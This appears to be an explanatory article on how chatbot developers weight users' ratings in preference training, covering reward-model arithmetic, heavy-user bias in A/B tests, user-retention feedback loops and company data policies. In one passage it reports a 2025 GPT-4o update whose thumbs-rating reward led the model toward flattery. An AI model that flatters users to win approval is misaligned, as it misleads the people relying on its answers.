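# Weighting users in AI feedback: by use, by person, or in favour of the disadvantaged

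## How user ratings become a training signal

A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts out as a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Predicting text well does not make a model helpful, so developers add a second stage, post-training, to steer it towards answers that people approve of. In much of this stage, people mark which of the model's answers they prefer, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers of that kind. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

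Feedback may come from paid annotators working to written guidelines or from ordinary users. A developer can decide how many answers each annotator judges, but not how many each user rates. One user might talk to the chatbot all day and rate it hundreds of times, while another opens it twice a month and rates it once. A developer who trains on user feedback therefore sets how much each person's ratings count, either deliberately or by default.

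Under usage weighting, every rating counts once, so a person's influence grows with the number of ratings they give. This favours heavy users, who use the system much more often than is typical and so have more chances to rate it. Under equal voice, every person has the same total weight, however many ratings they give. Compensatory weighting gives members of disadvantaged groups more weight per person than others, so that each group's share of the total weight exceeds its share of the population. In training, the three rules differ only in a single number for each person, their weight.

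### The forms of feedback

Some feedback is explicit, meaning that the user deliberately rates an answer, as with the familiar thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. ChatGPT also sometimes shows a user two replies to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, see a trade-off in collecting preferences this way. Users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but they aren't paid to choose carefully, and a company cannot slip in test questions with known answers to catch people who click at random. Emoji reactions are also explicit feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta model on the hearts that users can attach to a reply, though only about one message in a thousand receives one.

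Other feedback is implicit: the developer treats ordinary behaviour, such as a click, as a rating. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe one example in *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper on Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. A user who continues is presumably enjoying the conversation, but might be trying again after a bad answer. The researchers found behavioural signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they kept trained annotators' judgements as their main reward. The only predictions of user behaviour they ended up using were those of continuing and of giving a thumbs-up, which they used to select good training examples.

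Once a new version of the model is ready, the developer runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares how the two groups behave. If the results are good, the developer releases the new version. The test does not itself adjust the model, but it helps decide which version people get, so how it weights users matters too. Han and colleagues averaged over prompts, at least a million in each group, so a person who sent a hundred prompts counted a hundred times. Nie and colleagues used two measures. Engagement breadth averages each user's activity over the test period and then averages across users, so everybody counts once. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among those who used the product at all, so a large increase from one heavy user can offset small declines among many others.

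### Reward models, and training without one

During training, a model produces far more responses than people could rate, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, that predicts how much people would like the response.

The standard way to fit a reward model to choices between two answers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the usual version. If responses A and B have rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

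$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r(A)-r(B)), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half, and it approaches one as A's lead grows. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising a loss, a total penalty to which each recorded choice adds more if the reward model gave it a lower probability.

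For a single pair of responses the answer fits on one line. Write $p$ for the weighted share of ratings that prefer A, and $d$ for the reward gap $r(A)-r(B)$. The loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d)).$$

Its slope with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d)=p$, which means

$$d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of $p$. If raters with half the total weight prefer A, the gap is zero. If raters with three quarters of it do, the gap is log 3, about 1.10. The reward depends on the raters only through $p$, which depends partly on the weights. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) similarly proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when groups disagree, a single reward model fits the average of their preferences, with each group weighted by its probability of supplying the feedback.

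Users give a thumb or a heart to a single answer, with no second answer to compare. Developers train a classifier to predict whether a response will get the reaction. The same arithmetic applies, and the fitted score equals the log-odds of the weighted share of positive labels. Han and colleagues labelled a response 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, so the absence of a heart counts as a negative label. This matters for weighting because a person who chats all day and never presses the heart still produces many zeros that could enter the training data.

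Once the reward model exists, the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Developers usually combine several rewards. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried the heart reward at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It withdrew the update within days. Weights on people apply within each of these signals, separately from the weights on the signals themselves, and a developer can get either kind wrong while getting the other right.

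It is also possible to skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot straight from the recorded choices, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. As *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) explains, the method uses as its reward a quantity computed from the chatbot itself, namely how much more probable the response has become than it was under the starting model. Users' weights enter exactly as before. A derivation in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the result for one pair:

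$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $\pi(A)$ is the probability that the trained chatbot gives response A, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to the starting model. The log-odds of the weighted share appear again, but here they affect the chatbot directly. The method in *KTO* (2024) similarly trains directly on single answers marked good or bad, which cost less to collect and are far more plentiful than comparisons.

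### One formula for the three rules

Suppose person $i$ gave $N_i$ ratings, and write $\ell_{ij}$ for the loss on the $j$-th of them. All three weighting rules are cases of one objective:

$$L=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j}\ell_{ij}.$$

The inner sum, divided by $N_i$, is the average loss over one person's ratings. The outer sum takes a weighted average of these per-person losses, giving person $i$ the weight $w_i$. The formula comes from *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), which also describes it as a lottery. Each training step draws a person with probability proportional to $w_i$, then draws one of that person's ratings at random and trains on it.

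Setting $w_i=N_i$ gives usage weighting, which is a plain average over ratings because the two $N_i$ cancel. Setting $w_i=1$ for everybody gives equal voice. Dividing by $N_i$ is per-person normalisation, which Sana and colleagues describe as "one person, one voice". Setting $w_i=c$ for disadvantaged people, with $c$ greater than 1, and $w_i=1$ for everyone else gives compensatory weighting. The formula also covers other practices, such as Cai and Li's method of estimating how attentively each user chooses between answers and discarding the inattentive users, which amounts to setting $w_i=0$ for them.

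Usage weighting is the default. The standard Bradley–Terry loss sums over comparisons regardless of who made them, so a developer who simply pools the ratings and trains on them is using $w_i=N_i$. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, argues that this is a value judgement like any other, and that high-volume users will dominate unless someone corrects for them.

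### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot has 100 users, who give 1,000 ratings in total, and it could adopt one of three styles. Ten heavy users give 64 ratings each and want style X. Sixty ordinary users give 5 each and want Y. Thirty disadvantaged users give 2 each and want Z. The first three columns of figures show each style's share of the total weight under each rule.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | X's share against Z | Reward gap, X minus Z |
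|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage weighting | 64% | 30% | 6% | 0.79 | +1.32 |
| Equal voice | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| Compensatory weighting, c = 3 | 6% | 38% | 56% | 0.25 | −1.10 |

Each rule ranks a different style first, though the users and their opinions are the same throughout. The third result depends on $c$, because the disadvantaged users carry a total weight of $30c$ against 60 for the ordinary users, so Z overtakes Y once $c$ exceeds 2. The weight of a single rating changes more than the table suggests. Under equal voice, one rating from a disadvantaged user weighs 1/2 and one from a heavy user weighs 1/64, a ratio of 32 to 1. With $c=3$, the ratio is 96 to 1.

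The last two columns connect the example to the reward model. Suppose every rating is a choice between X and Z, and the ordinary users, who care for neither, split evenly. Under usage weighting, X gets the heavy users' 640 ratings and half of the ordinary users' 300, for a total of 790 out of 1,000. The log-odds of 0.79 are about +1.32. Under equal voice, X gets the 10 heavy users and half of the 60 ordinary users, or 40 of 100 people, a share of 0.40. With $c=3$, those 40 people have a weight of 40 out of 160, a share of 0.25. The reward for X relative to Z therefore changes from positive under usage weighting to negative under equal voice.

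The sign matters a great deal because training can greatly enlarge the lead of the style with more weight behind it. Suppose the starting model writes in X and Z equally often. Under the DPO equation with $\beta=1$, the trained chatbot would use X in 79, 40 or 25 percent of its answers, matching the weights. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds are raised to the tenth power. Under equal voice, people holding 40 percent of the weight would see their preferred style in fewer than 2 answers out of 100, and under usage weighting Z would almost disappear. Halpern and colleagues warn that in RLHF generally, hard optimisation can magnify a small error in aggregation into a large shift in behaviour. The choice of weights therefore often determines which style dominates, rather than giving each style a proportional share of the answers.

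The style with the most weight behind it does not always get the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues review a theorem about the ideal case, in which data are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score. In that case, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative, so second choices count. Suppose that the heavy users and the disadvantaged users all rank Y second, while the ordinary users still split evenly between X and Z, and that the comparisons cover all pairs of styles equally. With $c=3$, Z is the first choice of 56 percent of the weight, but its Borda score is 0.66 and Y's is 0.69, so Y, the compromise style, gets the highest reward. Z gets the highest reward only if $c$ is above about 3.3. Anyone who chose a compensatory weight by counting first choices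 would set it too low.

How far apart do usage weighting and equal voice get in general? If $p_i$ is the fraction of person $i$'s ratings that favour A, the difference between the two shares is

$$p_{\text{usage}}-p_{\text{equal}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(N_i,p_i)}{\bar N},$$

the covariance across people between how much they rate and what they prefer, divided by the average number of ratings per person. In the X-against-Z example this is 3.9/10, which accounts for the whole distance from 0.40 to 0.79. If heavy users want the same things as everyone else, the covariance is zero and it makes no difference to the expected result which of the two rules a developer picks. That can happen. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), an appendix compares a plain average over cases with one that first averages within each annotator, so that prolific annotators do not dominate, and the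 two differ by less than one point in every category. Unequal participation is harmless, on this measure, until it goes together with different tastes.

### Correcting a sample and compensating a group

Compensatory weighting is easy to confuse with representativeness correction, a more modest adjustment that brings a group back up to its share of a target population and no further. Survey statisticians do this routinely. If young men answer a poll less often than other people, the pollster gives each young man who did answer a weight above 1, so that young men make up the same share of the weighted sample as of the population. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends this correction for the people who label training data. The developer collects their characteristics, compares these with a census or a good survey, calculates weights that close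 the gap, and uses the weights in training. Sana and colleagues' weights are also a representativeness correction. They simulate the selection of a citizens' assembly, with quotas that match US adults on age, education, ethnicity and four other attributes, and set each rater's weight to that rater's probability of being picked.

Both practices give some people a $w_i$ above 1, so the weight alone doesn't show which one is being used. Of the 100 invented users, 30 are disadvantaged. If the target population is the chatbot's present users, equal voice already gives the disadvantaged their 30 percent, and any $c$ above 1 is compensatory. If the target is instead all adults in the country, 45 percent of whom are disadvantaged, many without access to the chatbot, each disadvantaged user needs a weight of about 1.9 to bring the group to 45 percent. Y still leads at that weight, with 47 percent.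 Only the part of $c=3$ above 1.9 is compensation, and only that part requires an argument that some people should count for more than others. The correction up to 1.9 requires an argument about which population's preferences the chatbot should reflect.

The rules also differ in what a developer has to know about the raters. Usage weighting requires no information about them. Equal voice requires knowing which ratings came from the same person, and both correction and compensation require knowing which group each rater belongs to.

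Outsiders mostly have to guess which rule a commercial chatbot follows, because laboratories seldom publish how they weight individual users. OpenAI names thumbs ratings as a reward signal and stresses that the relative weighting of signals shapes the model, but it gives no weights for individual users. Nie and colleagues are unusually open about their data. They cap each character at 3 percent of the conversations in the training set so that the model does not learn too much from a few popular characters, but their table of key constraints lists no equivalent cap for each user. Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap with public data because, as Sana and colleagues note, preference datasets rarely record in any detail who the raters were.

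## Why deployment feedback counts heavy users most

A rating reaches the training set only after somebody has opened the chatbot, asked it something and chosen to press a button, and people differ at each of these steps. Write $u_i$ for the number of answers person $i$ receives in a month and $r_i$ for the fraction of those answers that the person rates. The number of ratings is then

$$N_i=u_i\,r_i,$$

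and under usage weighting this number is the person's weight.

Because the two factors multiply, moderate differences in each can produce a large difference in weight. Someone who gets 50 answers a month and rates one in a hundred gives one rating every two months. Someone who gets 20 times as many answers and rates twice the share of them gives 20 ratings a month, which is 40 times as many. If 5 percent of users were like the second person and the rest were like the first, that 5 percent would have 68 percent of the total weight. People who never use the chatbot have $u_i=0$ and therefore no weight.

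The factors could also offset each other. If heavy users were half as likely as others to rate a given answer, perhaps because they no longer notice the buttons, the ratio would fall from 40 to 10. The first factor, use, is better documented than the second. No chatbot company seems to have published rating rates by level of use, so it is unclear whether heavy users rate a larger or smaller share of the answers they receive.

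### Who sends the messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, is the most detailed public account of a chatbot's traffic. By July 2025, 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Among users who had given their age, those between 18 and 25 sent about 46 percent of the messages. That share depends on both the number of young users and how much each of them writes, so it doesn't show that a young user sends more messages than an older one. Per person, people who signed up earlier have consistently sent more messages a day than people who signed up later, although use has grown within every sign-up cohort.

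The user base has since broadened. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter of the year, but the share from people over 35 was growing. Countries still differ widely in messages per inhabitant, with Austria ranked 11th, Tanzania 96th and Papua New Guinea 104th. These figures cover only consumer plans, not the company's coding agent or its business and education products.

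None of this shows how concentrated use is, since a country or an age group could owe its share to many moderately active people or to a few very active ones. OpenAI publishes usage data by age group and by whether a user's name is typically feminine or masculine, but there appears to be no public figure for the share of ChatGPT messages that comes from the most active 1 or 10 percent of users. The company evidently has the data. For part of their study, Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from the same group of about 130,000 users. One represented each person in proportion to the number of messages they sent, which follows usage weighting. The other took at most six messages from each person, which comes close to equal voice.

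A workplace tool gives a better view of how concentrated use is. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google provides to its developers. It had more than 10,000 users, and the median user made about 10 requests. The researchers sampled 372 people from above the median, who averaged about 97 turns each. If a request and a turn are the same thing, the more active half of users made at least 90 percent of the requests, even though all the users had the same employer and broadly the same job.

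Public voting arenas, websites where visitors compare the outputs of two unnamed models and vote for the better one, provide another source. *3D Arena*, which ranks systems that generate three-dimensional objects, has published the most about its voters. *3D Arena* (2025) reports that 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes, with a median of 8 and a mean of 15.2 per user. The less active half cast at most eight votes each, and together at most 26 percent of the total. The paper nevertheless describes engagement as broad, because only 3.7 percent of users cast more than 50 votes. The published bands of votes per user are consistent with those 3.7 percent, about 300 people, having cast anything from 12 percent of the votes to about 65 percent, so they don't show whether a few "super voters" dominate.

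Less data is available for language models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports around 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of under three each. That average is consistent with a few people voting very often and tens of thousands voting once.

Nobody can measure how concentrated votes are among heavy users of the French government's arena. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had received more than 250,000 votes and 300,000 visitors by February 2026. It requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, partly to protect privacy and partly to make taking part easy. This makes it impossible to count each visitor's votes across sessions, which would be necessary to weight visitors equally. The site's outreach also affects who votes. Its operators expect more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through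 a national digital-skills platform, and they suspect that use in education already explains why so many prompts concern science and schoolwork.

### Who presses the button

Most answers never receive a rating. At Google, Nam and colleagues found thumbs ratings on about 0.6 percent of turns and in about 2 percent of conversations. They attribute this to a lack of motivation, since a developer mid-task has little reason to stop and grade the assistant. Heart reactions at Meta are rarer, appearing on about one message in a thousand.

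OpenAI has not published how often ChatGPT users rate answers, but validation data from Chatterji and colleagues allow a rough estimate. They sampled one conversation in 10,000 over a year and found about 60,000 rated answers that the user had followed with another message. If the sample was drawn evenly from all traffic, there were some 600 million such ratings that year. Users sent perhaps 450 billion messages in the same period, judging by the daily totals at its start and end, so a little more than one message in a thousand led to such a rating. The true rate is higher because the sample leaves out ratings on the last answer of a conversation.

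When ratings are this rare, small differences in how often people rate answers greatly affect each person's weight. Someone who rates one answer in a hundred gets ten times the weight of an equally active person who rates one in a thousand.

Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude, describes these raters as a self-selected subset whose rated conversations may differ systematically from ordinary ones. It therefore uses the ratings to track trends over time, not to compare their absolute levels with general traffic.

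Mood probably matters as well. About three quarters of the Claude ratings from October and November 2024 were positive, as were 86 percent of those in the ChatGPT sample. Google's developers expressed negative feelings in about 7 percent of their turns and positive feelings in about 1 percent. The products and users differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people express different moods through buttons than in typed words. Nam and colleagues give a plausible reason why typed feedback contains more complaints than praise, which is that users often have to object to a bad answer to get a better one but never have to say thank you.

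*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) uses an example with assumed rates to show how far mood can distort the totals. Suppose half of all answers satisfy the user, satisfied users press thumbs-up 10 percent of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 20 percent of the time. The developer then sees a thumbs-up on 5 percent of answers and a thumbs-down on 10 percent, so only a third of the ratings are positive although half of the answers were good. The example also shows a limit of equal voice, because dividing by $N_i$ fixes a person's total weight but cannot recover the experiences that the person never rated.

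Quality control can give heavy users even more weight. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness by showing answers from a stronger and a weaker model and checking how often the user picks the stronger one. The estimate improves with every choice, so it is most reliable for people who rate a lot. In a simple version of their model, half of the users are attentive and pick the stronger model's answer 70 percent of the time, while the rest choose at random. One choice in favour of the stronger model raises the probability that a user is attentive from 50 to only 58 percent. Even someone who picks it every time needs seven choices to pass 90 percent. A developer who required 90 percent confidence would discard everybody with fewer than seven ratings, however carefully they had chosen.

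### Who appears during a test

Heavy users also gain influence in A/B tests, because only people who open the product while a test is running can take part. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) analysed this effect in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, as part of a project at Microsoft. Their first example is a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes all 100 heavy users and about 50 of the light users, so heavy users make up about two thirds of the test but only half of the population.

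In general, a person who visits on any given day with probability $p$ stays away for all $k$ days of a test with probability $(1-p)^k$. The person therefore enters the test with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| How often the person visits | 1-day test | 7-day test | 14-day test | 28-day test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every other day on average ($p=0.5$) | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Once in 20 days ($p=0.05$) | 5% | 30% | 51% | 76% |
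| Once in 100 days ($p=0.01$) | 1% | 7% | 13% | 25% |

A one-week test includes nearly everyone who comes every other day on average, but it misses 70 percent of those who come once in 20 days. Even a four-week test misses about a quarter of them.

How much this distorts the result depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues analyse the average benefit per user per day. People who never appear during the test add nothing to the total benefit, but they should still be counted when the total is divided by the number of users. The test leaves them out, so its estimate equals the true effect divided by the fraction of users who appear. If daily visit probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that fraction is $k/(k+1)$ for a test lasting $k$ days. A 14-day test would then estimate a true effect of 0.333 as 0.357, which is 0.024 too high. When the researchers simulated this case 100 times,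 the average overestimate was 0.022.

For longer tests the error is approximately

$$\frac{f(0)}{k}\times\text{true effect},$$

where $f(0)$ measures how densely users cluster near a visit probability of zero. Doubling the length of the test therefore only halves the error. The authors add that on many websites very light users are a significant proportion of the total, which makes $f(0)$ large.

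Their correction exploits this regularity. If $h(k)$ is the estimate after $k$ days, they compute

$$k\,h(k)-(k-1)\,h(k-1),$$

which cancels the part of the error that shrinks as $1/k$. In the evenly spread case it gives exactly the right answer, since $14\times0.3571-13\times0.3590$ is one third. To make full use of the data, they leave out each day in turn and average the results. The correction removed the error in their first simulation, to within chance. In a second simulation, the new feature also had a novelty effect that wore off with use, and the error fell only from 0.037 to 0.013. They say that the method also brought real short tests closer to long-term results, but they give no figures.

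An inflated estimate on this measure still has the right sign, so a harmful change would not look beneficial. A more serious mistake, getting the sign wrong, can occur when the measure averages each participant's typical experience and heavy and light users disagree. Suppose that a new version improves each visit by 1 point for 100 daily users and worsens each visit by 1.5 points for 100 light users. The average across all 200 people is −0.25. But only half of the light users appear on the first day, so the average among that day's 150 participants is +0.17, and the developer releases the version. A test that gives its participants equal voice can thus still favour heavy users in the population.

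### What happens when the ratings are pooled

The standard loss sums over ratings, so it does not correct the inequalities that have already built up. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) mainly argue that when a developer fits one reward model to everybody's ratings, a group's influence grows with how often its preferences occur in the data, and minorities' preferences lose out even if they are perfectly consistent.

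They tested the idea on 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters in three groups. One group preferred short answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their group's taste 80 to 85 percent of the time. They first trained one reward model on the ratings of three quarters of the raters and checked its predictions on the rest. They then sorted the ratings automatically into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each.

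| | One reward model | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Group that the single model served best | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| The two other groups | 41.2% and 40.3% | 68.8% and 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Gopinadh and colleagues call the group at 56.2 percent the majority and conclude that majority preferences dominated, but their design does not support this. Each group had 20 raters, and every rater judged between 15 and 18 prompts, so no group can have supplied much more than a third of the data. Something other than frequency must explain why one group did better, possibly chance. The test set had only about 15 raters and 240 comparisons, so the gap of 15.9 points is roughly twice its standard error. The single model's overall accuracy was also below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The reward model was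 a simple logistic regression on fixed numerical summaries of the text, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it.

The experiment illustrates that one reward model can serve conflicting tastes badly and that separate models can help. It does not show that influence follows frequency, because that would require keeping the tastes fixed and changing only how many ratings each group supplies. The log-odds formula for the reward gap supports that claim better than the experiment does, since the claim follows from it.

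### When badly served people leave

The users can also change from one round of training to the next, because people who get poor answers may give up on the product and stop supplying ratings. The next model learns less about what they want, serves them worse and drives more of them away.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, gave an early mathematical account of this loop. Let $n_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $R_k$ the average loss that the current model causes them, $\nu$ the fraction who stay at a given loss, and $b_k$ the number of newcomers. Then

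$$n_k^{(t+1)}=n_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k.$$

After each round, the developer retrains the model to minimise the average loss over current users. A larger group has more weight in that average, so retraining lowers the group's loss and raises its retention.

The loop can start even when groups are equal in size and served equally well. In one of their examples, half of the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the model's answer and the one they want. The best compromise is 0, which treats both groups alike. Suppose a fraction $e^{-R}$ of each group stays, where $R$ is the group's loss, and one group reaches 51 percent by chance. The model's answer then moves 0.02 towards the one that group wants. About 38.3 percent of the larger group now stay, against 35.3 percent of the smaller group. After newcomers arrive, the larger group has 51.1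 percent, so its lead over an even split has grown by a tenth. The lead keeps growing until the model gives the larger group exactly what it wants and the other group has almost vanished from the data.

The outcome depends on how strongly the model responds to the groups' relative sizes. If the loss is the distance rather than its square, the best answer is the larger group's position, however small its majority, and no pattern of retention can keep the balance between groups stable. Chatbot training with a weak penalty for drift also favours the larger group out of proportion to its size, so this version may be the more relevant one, although nobody appears to have tested the comparison.

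Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began with high and nearly equal accuracy for two groups of equal size. With ordinary training, accuracy for one group collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. With distributionally robust optimisation, accuracy held at about 80 percent. This method puts extra weight on the examples with the highest loss, so it protects a badly served group without needing to know who belongs to it.

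Their experiment with people tested text autocomplete. The researchers trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets, varying the fraction in African-American English from 10 to 90 percent, and recruited 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker reproduced ten tweets with the help of one of the predictors. Half of the workers received tweets in African-American English and half in Standard American English. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using such a system. The researchers put the answers into the formula above to project what would happen over time. In the projection, the robust method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for users of the majority dialect.

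This is real evidence that people like a tool less when its training data contain little of the language they are typing, but weaker evidence that they stop using it. The researchers assigned the workers tweets to type, whatever dialect the workers spoke, and people who say they would stop using a product may not do so. All the changes over time were simulated, because a live experiment would have cost too much.

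Later work has mostly extended the theory. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models how the balance between groups changes when a developer enforces a fairness rule, such as equal error rates, in every round. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models people choosing among competing services, so a user who leaves one can join another. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender system in which new users tend to resemble existing ones. One group ended up at 8.9 percent of users, though it had not been underrepresented at the start.

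The loop also undermines A/B tests. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) points out that a new algorithm gradually changes who stays, and that the mix of users can take a long time to settle. Developers usually test a new algorithm soon after building it, when the mix of users still reflects the old one. This problem adds to heavy-user bias, and the correction by Wang and colleagues cannot remove it, because the correction assumes that the new version doesn't change how often users visit.

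Evidence from AI assistants in actual use is scarce and mixed. Nam and colleagues measured the tone of developers' messages over four weeks and checked who returned in the next four. Developers with a more negative tone were less likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15, or about 2 percent of the variation, and they caution that it does not establish cause. They also found that conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns, compared with about 4 for neutral ones. Frustrated users may therefore produce more data than contented ones before they leave.

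ChatGPT's growth shows that an early imbalance among users doesn't always last. In the first months after its release, about 80 percent of active users with a recognisably gendered name had a masculine one. By June 2025 the figure was 48 percent, according to Chatterji and colleagues. What the model learned from early feedback did not keep women away, and in the formula the newcomers $b_k$ outweighed any departures. However, growth can hide the loop for years, and the loop may become visible only when few new users are left to join.

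The weighting rule affects how quickly the loop starts. Under usage weighting, a group begins to lose influence as soon as its members use the chatbot less, even if none of them leaves. Equal voice delays this loss until people stop rating altogether, but does not prevent it. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, each remaining user already counts once, and the loop still occurs.

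## What difference paying makes

The data policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give little reason to think that paying customers supply most of the feedback or that models mainly learn what those customers like. All three companies apply the same training rules to free users and individual subscribers, and by default they exclude business customers' conversations from training. Someone might expect paying customers to dominate because subscribers usually get higher usage limits and the people who use a chatbot most have the most reason to subscribe.

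### Whose conversations may enter training

According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans all share data for training by default, but users on all three can switch this off. If users who have opted out press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

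Anthropic gave everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans until 28 September 2025 to decide whether it could train on their chats, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Here too, a rating is a separate ground for training, whatever the user chose, according to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*. Withdrawing permission later stops future use of a user's chats, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says the data stay in models the company has already trained.

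Google may train on chats from personal accounts, with or without a paid AI plan, while a setting called Keep Activity is on. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, turning the setting off prevents this unless the user sends feedback. Google then collects the feedback along with up to the last 24 hours of chats.

The rules for organisations are stricter. OpenAI does not by default use content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare, or from its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Anthropic has the same default for its commercial products, with one large exception. If an employee rates an answer, Anthropic may train on that conversation, according to the commercial version of its *Is my data used for model training?* The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the rating buttons. Google's rules for customers of Workspace,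 its office software, are the strictest of the three. Google needs the customer's permission to train on their content, and it does not use their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to train the models behind Workspace's AI services.

| Product | Training on conversations | Effect of a rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Whole conversation may enter training, even after an opt-out |
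| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu | No, by default | No exception stated |
| OpenAI API | No, unless the organisation opts in | None until an owner enables feedback |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | If the user allows it | Whole conversation may enter training |
| Claude for Work, Anthropic API | No, by default | Whole conversation may enter training |
| Gemini app, personal accounts | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Feedback and recent chats may enter training, even with the setting off |
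| Gemini in Google Workspace | Only with the customer's permission | No training of the models behind Workspace's AI |
| Gemini API | Free tier yes, paid tier no | Separate privacy terms cover feedback |

Contrary to the common assumption, a developer who starts paying for the Gemini API drops out of the data (last row of the table). Google's price list marks free use as "used to improve our products" and paid use as not. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, even free use of AI Studio, a website for trying out the models, counts as paid and so is excluded if the account has active billing. However, the promise not to use paid data is about prompts and responses. An earlier version, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), left feedback under the company's general privacy policy.

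Under usage weighting, some of the heaviest users therefore have no weight at all. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists unlimited messages with GPT-5.5 Instant among the benefits of an Enterprise subscription, so an employee could receive thousands of answers a month, a very large $u_i$, and still contribute nothing to training. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains how API customers can opt in to sharing data, but the setting for sharing ordinary traffic is unavailable to Enterprise organisations and to those whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain.

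When OpenAI wants business data, it sometimes pays for it. Some API customers who share their traffic get free tokens, the units of text by which the company bills. They get up to 1 million a day on its larger models and 10 million on its smaller ones, or a quarter of that if they are in the two lowest usage tiers.

These rules cover which data a company may train on, but not how much of that data it actually uses. Users are also just one source of human feedback. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* lists AI trainers, employees and red teamers (people who deliberately try to provoke bad answers) alongside users whose settings allow it. So even if subscribers supplied most of the user ratings, they might supply only a modest share of all human feedback.

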